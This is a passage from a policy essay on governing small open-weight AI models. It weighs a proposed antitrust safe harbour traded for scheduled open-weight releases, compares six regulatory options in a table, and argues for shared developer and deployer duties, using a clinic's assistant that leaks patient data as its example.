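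The rule would do almost nothing to stop people who want to cause harm, since they can remove the safeguards. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, but people could remove the safeguards from those models too. Truth on the Market argues that companies providing access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders", those who can prevent misuse at the lowest cost. That is plausible for hosted models, where the company can see suspicious accounts and payments. It helps little when a fraudster has a 2 GB model file on a laptop, because no company is providing access. Food hygiene rules are worth having although they do not stop poisoners, and a rule against careless deployment can likewise be worth having even if criminals ignore it.

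### The safe-harbour proposal

Leading American AI companies want an antitrust safe harbour, meaning protection from competition law when they cooperate on security. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to stop that law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Companies have also sought a broader exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration has called this bid "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse.

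The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would require any company that claimed the protection to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. American companies now publish weights irregularly and by choice, so product developers cannot plan around these releases and often start with Chinese models. The institute expects regular releases to give developers an American alternative, and competition between hosts to keep prices close to the cost of computing.

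Slater would ask developers to do only what their knowledge and control allow. The Manhattan Institute would ask companies for weights they might otherwise keep, and for an outside evaluation while the developer can still change the model. The evaluation would be well timed, but like the review MacCarthy wants, it would help the clinic only if it covered everyday work and the compressed versions that people run.

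The trade would also bind only companies that wanted antitrust protection, which leaves out Chinese developers and hobbyists. A fixed schedule might pressure evaluators to approve a model on time. The proposal is therefore more promising as a way to increase the supply of evaluated models than as a safety rule for models already in use.

### Comparing the options

The table gives rough judgements of six policies for small open models. Cost includes lost benefits as well as money.

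| Policy | Good-faith failure | Misuse | Enforceability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication ban | Weak, and may leave people with older models | Useful against a new dangerous ability, weak against one more small model | Fair before release, poor afterwards | High |
| Export licences | Very weak, because domestic users keep the model | Can delay some foreign developers | Good for chips, poor for published files | Medium to high |
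| Lower compute thresholds | Weak, because compute predicts compliance poorly | Some early warning about capable models | Good for known developers | High, because they cover many more developers |
| Developer documentation duties | Moderate, if deployers use the documents | Weak | Good for companies, poor for anonymous uploaders | Low |
| Configuration rules | Strong for products and professional use | Weak | Good for hospitals and phone makers, very poor at home | Medium, lower with shared tests |
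| Liability | Moderate, because it encourages care but usually acts after harm | Some deterrence if police or victims can identify the user | Depends on victims noticing the harm and proving its cause | Low at first, unpredictable later |

Liability looks cheap partly because many victims never sue. An older applicant who never sees the café's advertisement will not know that it excluded her. Public enforcement can help, and California mostly relies on it. WilmerHale found that only one law in the state's latest set, on companion chatbots for children, lets the people harmed sue. Enforcement of the rest depends on how much time the attorney general and state agencies have.

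Developer and deployer duties may work better together because each side has information the other lacks. A clinic can test whether its assistant leaks names in Polish, but only the developer knows how much Polish medical text was in the model's training data. The developer cannot know that the clinic's booking software sometimes puts two patients' notes in one email. The clinic can use the developer's documents to avoid an unsuitable model and focus its tests on known weaknesses.

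Deployers also need to report faults to developers and hosting sites. If three clinics report the same leak from files with the same hash, the developer can correct the next version and the hosting site can warn everyone else. A rule that required only documentation would not make anyone read the warnings or test the product. But if only deployers had duties, thousands of clinics might each have to discover the same fault.

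Some developers will be anonymous, abroad or unwilling to publish anything. A clinic that wants to use one of their models would have to do more of the testing itself or choose a better-documented model. If enough hospitals and phone makers chose the documented models, developers beyond a regulator's reach would have a commercial reason to publish their tests.
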